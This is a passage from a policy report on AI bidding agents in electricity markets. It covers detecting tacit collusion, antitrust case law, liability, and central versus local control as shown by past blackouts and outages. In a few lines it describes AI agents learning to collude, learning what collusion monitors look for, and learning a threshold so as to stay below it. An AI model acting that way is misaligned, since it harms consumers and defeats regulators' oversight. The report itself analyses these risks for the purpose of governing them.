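| Pairs that do not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged pairs, or about 16 percent, actually coordinate. If each pair takes an inspector two weeks to investigate, checking them all would take about 25 inspectors a year. The 1 percent rate of coordination assumed here is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 0.1 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged pairs would be coordinating.

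A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If it were equally accurate, about 90 true flags and 25 false ones would remain. But a shared forecast could cause the same error in two tests that both use bids, so the second should use other evidence, such as a replay.

Inspectors can also look where coordination is more likely. If they screened only 1,000 pairs in congested parts of the grid, and 10 percent of those coordinated, 95 of the 140 flags would be right.

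A flag therefore justifies a request for records but not a fine. Idowu and colleagues recommend a similar progression, from closer scrutiny after a weak signal to penalties when the evidence is strong. Automatically suspending every flagged pair would remove 495 innocent pairs from the market.

### Who is responsible

Suppose a replay shows that A's and B's programs respond to each other. If A's traders set their program to punish B for every price cut, and B's program merely adapted, A is mainly responsible. If the supplier designed both programs to maximise its customers' combined profit, the supplier is responsible. If managers at both companies noticed the pattern and left the programs running, both companies share responsibility. But if two separately built programs learned the pattern while nobody was monitoring them, perhaps nobody did anything unlawful.

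Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular party's conduct. By that test, both companies in the two-battery example caused the price rise, because the price would have stayed at 100 dollars if either had offered its full capacity. The result is stranger when 20 batteries follow one faulty forecast and losing 15 is enough to cause a blackout. Each owner can truthfully say that its own battery made no difference, so only the forecast's supplier meets the test.

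Idowu and colleagues consider it extraordinarily difficult to trace collusion to particular parts of an agent's neural network or episodes in its training. Several businesses may also have shaped the agent, including the developer of the underlying model, the firm that adapted the model, the company that used the agent and the platform where it interacted with other agents. The agent itself cannot be sued because it is not a legal person.

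Agents are easy to copy and alter. In an example by Idowu and colleagues, a regulator penalises "Model A" and its developer releases "Model A.1" with 1 percent of its parameters changed. Regulators should therefore penalise the infrastructure company or the supplier rather than the agent. Agent identifiers would help investigators find the responsible company or supplier.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

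Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement. Parallel prices alone do not prove one, because rivals may each independently find it profitable to charge the same high price. A plaintiff without direct proof of an agreement needs additional evidence, which courts call "plus factors", such as a motive to collude or conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market.

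Shared software can supply the missing agreement. Lawyers picture such a conspiracy as a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, its customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. The leading new case is *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Hotel guests allege that Atlantic City casinos continuously sent private data on room prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker, which combined the data and recommended a price to each casino. The casinos allegedly accepted these recommendations 90 percent of the time, and the supplier, Cendyn, allegedly scored them on how often they overrode the program.

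A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the casinos themselves, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The appeals court reversed that decision in July 2026. It noted that room rates had risen while occupancy fell, which is odd for casinos because they earn most of their money from gambling and benefit from full hotels. The ruling means only that the guests' claims are plausible enough to proceed. *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reports that the court refused to reconsider in October.

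The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, had reached the opposite result in 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a similar case about Las Vegas hotels and the same supplier. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference mainly to the Las Vegas plaintiffs not alleging that the software used one hotel's confidential information to set another's prices. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* finds that lower courts draw the same distinction, but criticises the Third Circuit for relying on general suspicions about pricing algorithms that were not in the complaint.

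The Justice Department has concentrated on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a proposed judgment that would stop one large apartment manager, Willow Bridge, from using pricing tools that rely on rivals' confidential data. The department says it does not need evidence of direct communication between competitors. National Law Review lists the use of rivals' current private data among the main risk factors in the department's settlements. The proposed settlement with RealPage, from November 2025, would bar the company from training its models on private data less than 12 months old. In electricity, data that old would reveal little about a battery's current charge, but a program could still learn from it how a rival usually reacts.

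States have passed their own laws, mostly about rent, but California's AB 325 covers every industry. It prohibits using shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the software's prices. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* says the law was meant to clarify that algorithmic collusion is illegal. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* notes that neither California nor New York distinguishes between public and private data. That could matter in electricity, where bidding programs learn a great deal from published figures.

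Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that an injunction is blocking New York's law, which RealPage says violates its freedom of speech.

| Case or law | What it covers | Latest status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Las Vegas hotels, no alleged pooling of private data | Dismissed; Supreme Court refused to hear it in April 2026 |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi* | Atlantic City casinos, alleged pooling | Revived in July 2026; rehearing refused in October |
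| *United States v. RealPage* | Rent software and landlords | Several settlements; Willow Bridge judgment proposed in 2026 |
| California, AB 325 | Shared pricing software in any industry | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, Donnelly Act amendment | Rent software | Blocked; state asked the court to lift the injunction in October 2026 |
| Connecticut, Antitrust Act amendment | Rent software, except where it uses public data | In force since 1 January 2026 |
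| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Rent software | Enacted in 2026 |

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty is somewhat broader. It prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. A company may still adapt to what it sees its rivals doing. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume agencies that knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from the message. In *VM Remonts*, also from 2016, the Court held that a company can be liable for an outside supplier's collusion if the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

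Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has since examined the market for AI agents in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, though its opinions do not bind companies.

A and B would face a serious case in both the US and Europe if they knowingly let one supplier use each company's private plans to set the other's bids. If their programs came from different suppliers and learned only from market data, there would probably be no agreement or concerted practice to prove. Energy market-abuse rules might still apply, especially in Europe.

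### Methods borrowed from cartel cases

Idowu and colleagues try to close this gap by drawing on the methods authorities use against human cartels. They group these methods into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest a version of each for AI agents.

**Sanctions** make collusion less profitable. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros for years of price coordination. An AI agent could instead lose part of its reward, its access to certain tools or its place in the market. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of Q-learning programs in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. The researchers built that penalty into the learning process, but a regulator would have to fine the company and rely on it to retrain the program.

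**Leniency** rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel it belonged to. But a program that has learned to hold back power may contain no representation of collusion that it could report.

A proposal by Banerjee avoids this problem by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. A regulator could promise to cover whatever a seller loses if its rival punishes it for cutting its price, which would give the seller a strong incentive to cut. If the promise worked, collusion would collapse and the regulator would never have to pay. In practice it would be hard to administer, because a rival that cuts its own price in response may be punishing the seller or simply competing. Agents might also take turns colluding and claiming the reward.

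**Monitoring** could include separate AI agents that look for collusion and earn nothing from the market. The bidding agents may learn what the monitors look for, and monitors built on the same model as the bidding agents could have the same blind spots.

**Market design** makes collusion harder to sustain, for example by hiding bids until the auction is over. There is a precedent in container shipping, where the European Commission was concerned that shipping lines were using public announcements to signal price rises to one another. In 2016 the lines agreed to change the practice and were not fined. However, such restrictions can also hinder useful cooperation, and agents may find other signals, such as the timing of their bids.

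**Governance** covers how companies supervise their systems. The team that tunes a bidding agent for profit should not also set the threshold at which the company investigates that agent. New agents could start in simulation and move to small real markets before they handle large batteries. But human review is slow, and agents may change their strategies within hours.

The proposals as a whole are untested. Idowu and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that the methods can interfere with one another. For example, an agent that can send only a few fixed messages may be unable to report a rival.

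### Fault or outcome

Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if someone proves it did something wrong, such as arranging the collusion or failing to run a reasonable test. Under outcome-based liability, often called strict liability, it pays if its system contributed to the harm, however careful it was.

Outcome-based liability is attractive mainly because it does not require anyone to prove intent in a neural network. A and B would both owe money for the hours when they raised the price, and could recover some of it from their suppliers by contract. They would also have a reason to take precautions that a regulator could not observe, such as setting the program to give less weight to future profits.

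A regulator would still have to establish what the competitive price would have been, and company A cannot inspect company B's program to see whether the two are likely to collude. If the regulator fined all 590 flagged pairs equally, companies that had not coordinated would pay about 84 percent of the total. Some companies would give up useful software to avoid the risk of a fine. At a Brussels conference in October, Mark Meador of the US Federal Trade Commission argued that authorities should act on proven harm without deterring lawful conduct, according to Crowell & Moring's *7th EU Competition Law Conference* (2026).

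The EU already applies strict liability to defective products, and its member states have until 9 December 2026 to extend it explicitly to software, including AI. Under the new rules, people can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a higher electricity bill alone. The Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

A regulator could also recover the extra profit without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A and B would each return $11,500 for every hour they raised the price. This would compensate customers but would hardly deter collusion, because a company that is caught half the time would still keep half the profit.

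A regulator could establish fault where there was none at first by giving the companies formal notice. It would show each company the pattern in its own bids, without revealing its rival's plans, and require the company to explain the pattern or change its program. A company that did neither could no longer claim ignorance. Companies would still keep what they had earned before the notice, unless the regulator could also recover that profit. The notice would have to bind the company and every later version of its program, since otherwise a company could comply by installing a slightly updated version.

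## Central control or independent parts: what past failures show

Fines and repayments come after the harm and cannot restart a grid, so governments also have to decide in advance how much of an infrastructure to place under *central control*. Under central control, one body can see the whole system and give binding orders to its parts. This can stop a local fault from spreading, but a fault in the central system affects every part at once.

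### Ten operators and one fault

Suppose ten AI operators each fail on 1 percent of days. On average, 0.1 of them fail per day, whether they are independent or share a fault. The difference lies in how often they fail together. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least five fail on the same day is:

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000000024

The sum runs from *k* = 5 to *k* = 10, and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* operators out of ten. If all ten depend on one program and fail only when it fails, the chance is 1 percent.

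| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | about 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least five fail | about 2.4 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

Outages are more frequent with independent operators, because at least one is down on nearly one day in ten. But a grid can usually cover for one missing operator. With independent operators, it would lose five or more at once about once every 113,000 years, compared with once every 100 days under the shared program.

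Real systems lie between these extremes, and even a little sharing makes joint failure much more likely. If only a tenth of each operator's failures come from a common forecast, the chance that at least five operators fail together is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 40,000 times the chance if their failures were fully independent.

The calculation overstates the benefit of independence because it assumes that one operator's failure has no effect on the others. In a power grid, when a line or plant fails, the remaining ones have to take over its load. If one failure in ten spread to all the other operators because nobody noticed it in time, the independent operators would suffer a general failure on about 1 percent of days, as often as the shared program. Whether independence makes a grid more resilient therefore depends on how well its parts can contain a local failure.

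### When nobody sees the whole grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada that was home to about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it interrupted 61,800 MW of demand and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

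The blackout began at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, whose monitoring computers started to fail at 14:14. Control room staff had no backup tools to show them the state of the grid and no procedure for checking that their alarms still worked, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally. From 15:05, three high-voltage lines failed one after another because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Staff had roughly an hour in which they could have cut off some customers to reduce the load on the remaining lines. After another important line failed at 16:05:57, the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid in less than five minutes.

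A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to notice such trouble from outside. But it was using old data for some of its live monitoring, and its model of the grid lacked current readings from a neighbouring utility's line. MISO and the next coordinator, PJM, had no joint procedure for handling a problem that one of them spotted in the other's area. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO the necessary authority over it, though the inquiry concluded that MISO should have issued orders anyway. NERC, which wrote the industry's reliability standards, identified seven violations but could not penalise anyone for them.

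The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's main recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and NERC's first enforceable standards took effect in 2007. Neither that recommendation nor the law put the whole grid under one control room, so utilities still operated their own switches but had to follow the rules.

Europe had its own warning on 4 November 2006, when the German grid company E.ON Netz had to switch off a double high-voltage line over the River Ems so that a shipyard could move the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* to the sea. E.ON Netz had planned the shutdown with neighbouring grid companies for 1 a.m. the next day, but it brought the time forward to 10 p.m. and told them only three hours ahead. Under the basic safety rule of grid operation, called N-1, the loss of any single line or plant must not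 start a cascade. E.ON Netz did not calculate whether its grid would still meet this rule, and its staff relied on experience.

Soon the flow on another line, between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE, neared the level at which RWE's equipment would disconnect it. Staff at E.ON Netz had paid too little attention to the different settings at the two ends of the line. At 22:10 they connected two parts of a substation, expecting the flow to fall. Simulations in the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid companies, indicate that this instead raised the flow by about 50 MW. The line disconnected, others followed, and the continental grid split into three areas.

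The western area was short of about 9,000 MW, and automatic equipment cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling further. More than 15 million households lost power. The north-eastern area had too much generation, and wind farms that had disconnected in the first moments automatically reconnected and increased the surplus. Most grid managers had no live data from small plants on local networks. Many did not know that the grid had split, according to ERGEG's *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), a report by Europe's energy regulators. Seven attempts to reconnect the western and north-eastern areas failed before one succeeded. The three areas were one grid again after 38 minutes.

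UCTE and ERGEG judged Europe's decentralised system differently in their reports. UCTE thought that the grid companies' separate responsibilities had "demonstrated their efficiency", because automatic equipment and local decisions prevented a continent-wide blackout. ERGEG pointed out that Europe had only voluntary operating rules and no central supervisory system, and recommended carefully studying a "somewhat more centralised approach". Neither assessment was fully independent, because UCTE's members were assessing themselves and ERGEG relied on the companies' data without auditing it.

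Both could be right, because they described different parts of the evening. Local automatic equipment worked well in the first seconds after the split, when no central controller could have reacted fast enough. The lack of an overview caused harm in the half hour before, when a proper calculation could have prevented the split, and again while companies tried to reconnect areas they could only partly see.

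UCTE asked for a platform on which every grid manager could see the state of the whole grid, and for live data from power plants on local networks. Grid companies later built such a platform. A 2009 EU law created ENTSO-E and the procedure for binding network codes. EU-wide rules on operating the grid became law in 2017, more than ten years after the 2006 blackout.

### One program and its identical backup

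Britain's air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 went the other way, because a central system worked for years and then failed completely. The company NATS runs a program that extracts the British part of each flight plan and passes it to controllers. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which Britain's aviation regulator commissioned, traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

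1. Eurocontrol added extra waypoints to the plan, as part of its standard processing, and sent it to NATS.
2. NATS's program looked for the point at which the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
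4. The program now had a flight that left British airspace long before it arrived. To avoid giving controllers corrupt data, it shut itself down.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, followed the same steps and shut down too.

This took about 20 seconds. In its preliminary report, NATS explained that the backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds. These would have protected it from a fire or a power cut, but not from an error in the logic both programs shared.

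Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so at busy times. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Aviation News reports that about 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. Military flights continued almost as normal because their controllers did not use the program.

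The program did protect safety by stopping. NATS reported no safety incidents, and about three-quarters of the planned flights still operated. The program had also processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing a delay. Its record of one failure in roughly 1,800 days is much better than the 1 percent in the earlier example. However, a single failure is not enough to estimate a rate.

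Two changes could have made this failure much smaller. If the program had set aside the one plan it could not process, a person would have had only that plan to enter. A backup with different logic might have handled the plan correctly, though at extra cost. NATS chose to repair the existing code and recommended better response procedures. Its engineers took until 14:32 to restore automatic processing, partly because the program's log did not identify the plan that caused the failure. The company found that one person with an overview of the incident could have sped up the most important decisions. A system can therefore have both more varied programs and a more centralized emergency team.

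The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 spread further because so many organisations had bought the same product. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. The update called for 21 values but the program supplied only 20, which made the computers crash. Many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were down, less than 1 percent of those running Windows.

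Airlines around the world cancelled flights. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 over five days because the software that matches crews to aircraft could not catch up with the changes. Other large American airlines had the same fault but recovered sooner, so how each company had built and repaired its systems also mattered.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines had crashed and technicians had to repair them one at a time. A supervisor who orders a supplier to withdraw a faulty forecast would face a similar problem, because the order helps only those who have not yet used the forecast. Sending updates in stages limits how many users receive a fault before it is discovered. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged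 releases.

### Many parts that react alike

Separate owners and equipment do not guarantee independence. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, although no central system had failed. Most of the roughly trillion-dollar cost that SIPRI attributes to the crash was a fall in market value that soon reversed.

The American financial regulators' inquiry described a feedback loop. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell at a later date) tied to the value of leading American shares. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and resold them rapidly to one another. That raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, so the investor's program sold faster. Under its rule,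 a rise in volume from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute would raise its sales from about 900 to about 4,500 a minute.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Shares on other exchanges kept falling for a while, and some traded for a cent.

Within weeks, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, which they began replacing with moving price limits in 2013. The limits for large companies' shares are normally 5 percent above and below the recent average price. If trading stays at a limit for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. Separate limits can halt the entire American stock market, as they did four times in March 2020.

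Data centres in northern Virginia reacted alike for a more physical reason. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage drops within about a minute and a half. Many data centres have power supplies that count such disturbances and switch to backup power after a fixed number, often three within a minute. According to NERC's review, around 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once. The frequency and voltage rose, and grid operators had to reduce generation. Staff had to reconnect the data centres manually.

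Each data centre had chosen a reasonable setting to protect its own computers. Its designers had no particular reason to ask what would happen if dozens of neighbours chose the same one. If the 1,500 MW had been divided equally among five different settings, the grid might have lost 300 MW at a time, or less if the disturbance ended early.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 combined several of these weaknesses. Digital Substation reports that both countries lost all connected demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which summarises the official inquiry, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

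Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. When a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing this power, so the voltage rises and may push the next plant past its own safety limit. At 12:32:57, plants supplying 355 MW disconnected in the Granada area. Another 727 MW followed 19 seconds later in Badajoz, and 928 MW across several provinces one second after that. At 12:33:21, the power lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

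The three losses add up to about 2,000 MW, less than the 3,000 MW that continental Europe's fast reserves can replace. But those reserves replace missing power and do not correct excessive voltage. Automatic equipment in both countries cut off customers, as it had in 2006, but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers was the wrong remedy because it reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up.

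ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Conventional plants controlled voltage less effectively than the grid needed. Protective settings disconnected some plants earlier than the rules allowed. Spain's grid manager also had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on manually. About 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

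Coordination between countries had even contributed slightly. Earlier that day, the French and Spanish grid operators had followed a joint protocol to calm oscillations in the power flow. The protocol worked, but it also reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* offers some support for central control, since it recommends better monitoring, closer coordination and more data exchange between grid managers and plants. Small plants that grid managers could not see were a problem again, as in 2006, because household solar panels also disconnected as the voltage rose.

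The speed of the blackout, however, is a reason not to give a distant controller more direct control over equipment. Spain already had a national grid manager, and only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss and the separation from France. A European supervisor would have had no more time. The inquiry best supports common rules for how equipment must respond, along with equipment that responds automatically on site. Europe's regional centres already help draw such lessons, because they must investigate a blackout of this size, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

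### What failures without AI can show

AI caused none of these failures. The selling program at the centre of the 2010 crash, the NATS program and the data centres' power supplies all followed fixed rules that people had written, although SIPRI presents the crash as a case of AI systems interacting badly. In Ohio and northern Germany, people made the most important mistakes.

The failures are still good evidence about the infrastructure that AI operators would run. A power line overloads in the same way whether a person or an AI agent misjudges the flow. Two copies of a program share its errors, however the developer produced it. An AI operator in a control room with broken alarms would rely on the same outdated information as the staff it replaced.

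These failures are weaker evidence about learning systems. The data centres' power supplies applied the same threshold every time, whereas an AI operator may discover a threshold and change its behaviour to stay below it. AI could also remove some old weaknesses. A program that calculated whether each switching action would meet the N-1 rule might have stopped E.ON Netz from opening the line over the Ems.

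Past failures also give a biased picture of how often each design fails, because governments investigate blackouts but not the times when a coordinator's phone call prevented one. These cases therefore can't supply the failure rates for the earlier calculation. They do show that both kinds of failure occur, and that people often mistake duplicated or separately owned equipment for independent equipment.

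### Central monitoring with local control

One compromise is to let a central body monitor the whole system while each company keeps control of its own equipment. In a market with many batteries, each company could send the body its output every minute, along with its plans and software version. If 20 batteries running the same version suddenly stopped discharging, the body would warn their owners, who could switch to a preset bid. If the body's monitoring failed, the batteries would keep working.

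This design addresses what went wrong before the 2006 split, provided the body keeps each company's plans confidential.

The monitor has two weaknesses. A warning that a person must read is too slow to stop a 24-second cascade. People also come to rely on the monitor, and if it breaks, they can mistake the lack of alarms for normal operation, as happened at FirstEnergy. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal to show that it is working, so that a missing signal triggers a check.

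Some problems may need orders as well as warnings. Tapia and colleagues simulated a grid in which players' individual choices could leave everyone stuck in a bad outcome. They suggest that a central authority might restore the best outcome, but their model did not test how such an authority might fail.

### Splitting the grid into islands

Automatic splitting works much faster. Equipment at chosen points disconnects one part of the grid from another when it detects a dangerous disturbance, and each part then runs as an electrical island. Europe's grid split by accident in 2006, whereas engineers choose the boundaries of planned islands so that each side can roughly supply itself.

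Suppose a northern area generates 12,000 MW and uses 10,000, while a southern area generates 8,000 MW and uses 10,000. If the grid split between them, the south would be 2,000 MW short and would have to cut off a fifth of its demand. If engineers moved the boundary to put a 2,000 MW plant on the southern side, both areas would balance. But the right boundary changes with wind, sun and battery output, so one that works at noon may be a poor choice in the evening.

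Direct-current links are another way to limit the spread of a blackout. Most of Québec escaped the 2003 blackout because only these links connected the province to its neighbours, and disturbances pass through them less easily. However, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that they do not provide instant support when a plant fails.

Splitting a grid also does more to protect the stable part than the failing part. When the lines to France disconnected in 2025, the rest of Europe suffered no significant disturbance, but the grids of Spain and Portugal still collapsed. Reconnecting the separated parts then takes care because their frequencies have to be close. In 2006, several attempts to reconnect at a difference of around 0.3 hertz failed before one succeeded at about 0.18 hertz.

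Splitting a power grid into islands can contain an AI operator's bad decision, but it may make tacit collusion easier because islands, like congested power lines, shut out competitors. Whoever splits the grid should therefore be ready to cap or fix prices on an island until it reconnects.

### Halts at set limits

The third option is to stop automated activity when a price, a voltage or a rate of change crosses a set limit. Like a minimum offer or a ramp limit, this works before anyone has found the cause. The five-second pause in 2010 was enough to interrupt a loop that was too fast for people to follow.

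Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to value related funds. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. Regulators acknowledged that it had not worked as intended, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt locked them in. An AI operator that learns where a limit lies might also rush to act before the limit stops it.

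An electricity market is harder to halt than a share market because people still need power while trading is stopped. In June 2022 a long run of high prices in Australia automatically triggered a low price cap. Some generators could not cover their fuel costs under the cap and withdrew their offers. The market operator, AEMO, then suspended the whole market for about nine days and ordered plants to run. Halting an electricity market therefore requires someone with the authority and information to take over, so this apparently decentralised safeguard depends on central control.

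A market pause works best if it applies to everyone at once, since otherwise trading moves to wherever it is still possible, as it did from futures to shares in 2010. Equipment should instead respond in steps, with different units reacting at different levels. If every battery or data centre disconnects at the same limit, the protection itself causes a sudden loss of supply or demand, as in Virginia.

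A central body has to assign the levels because no company knows its rivals' settings, as with an output limit for a whole fleet of batteries. It can do so without a live connection to the equipment.
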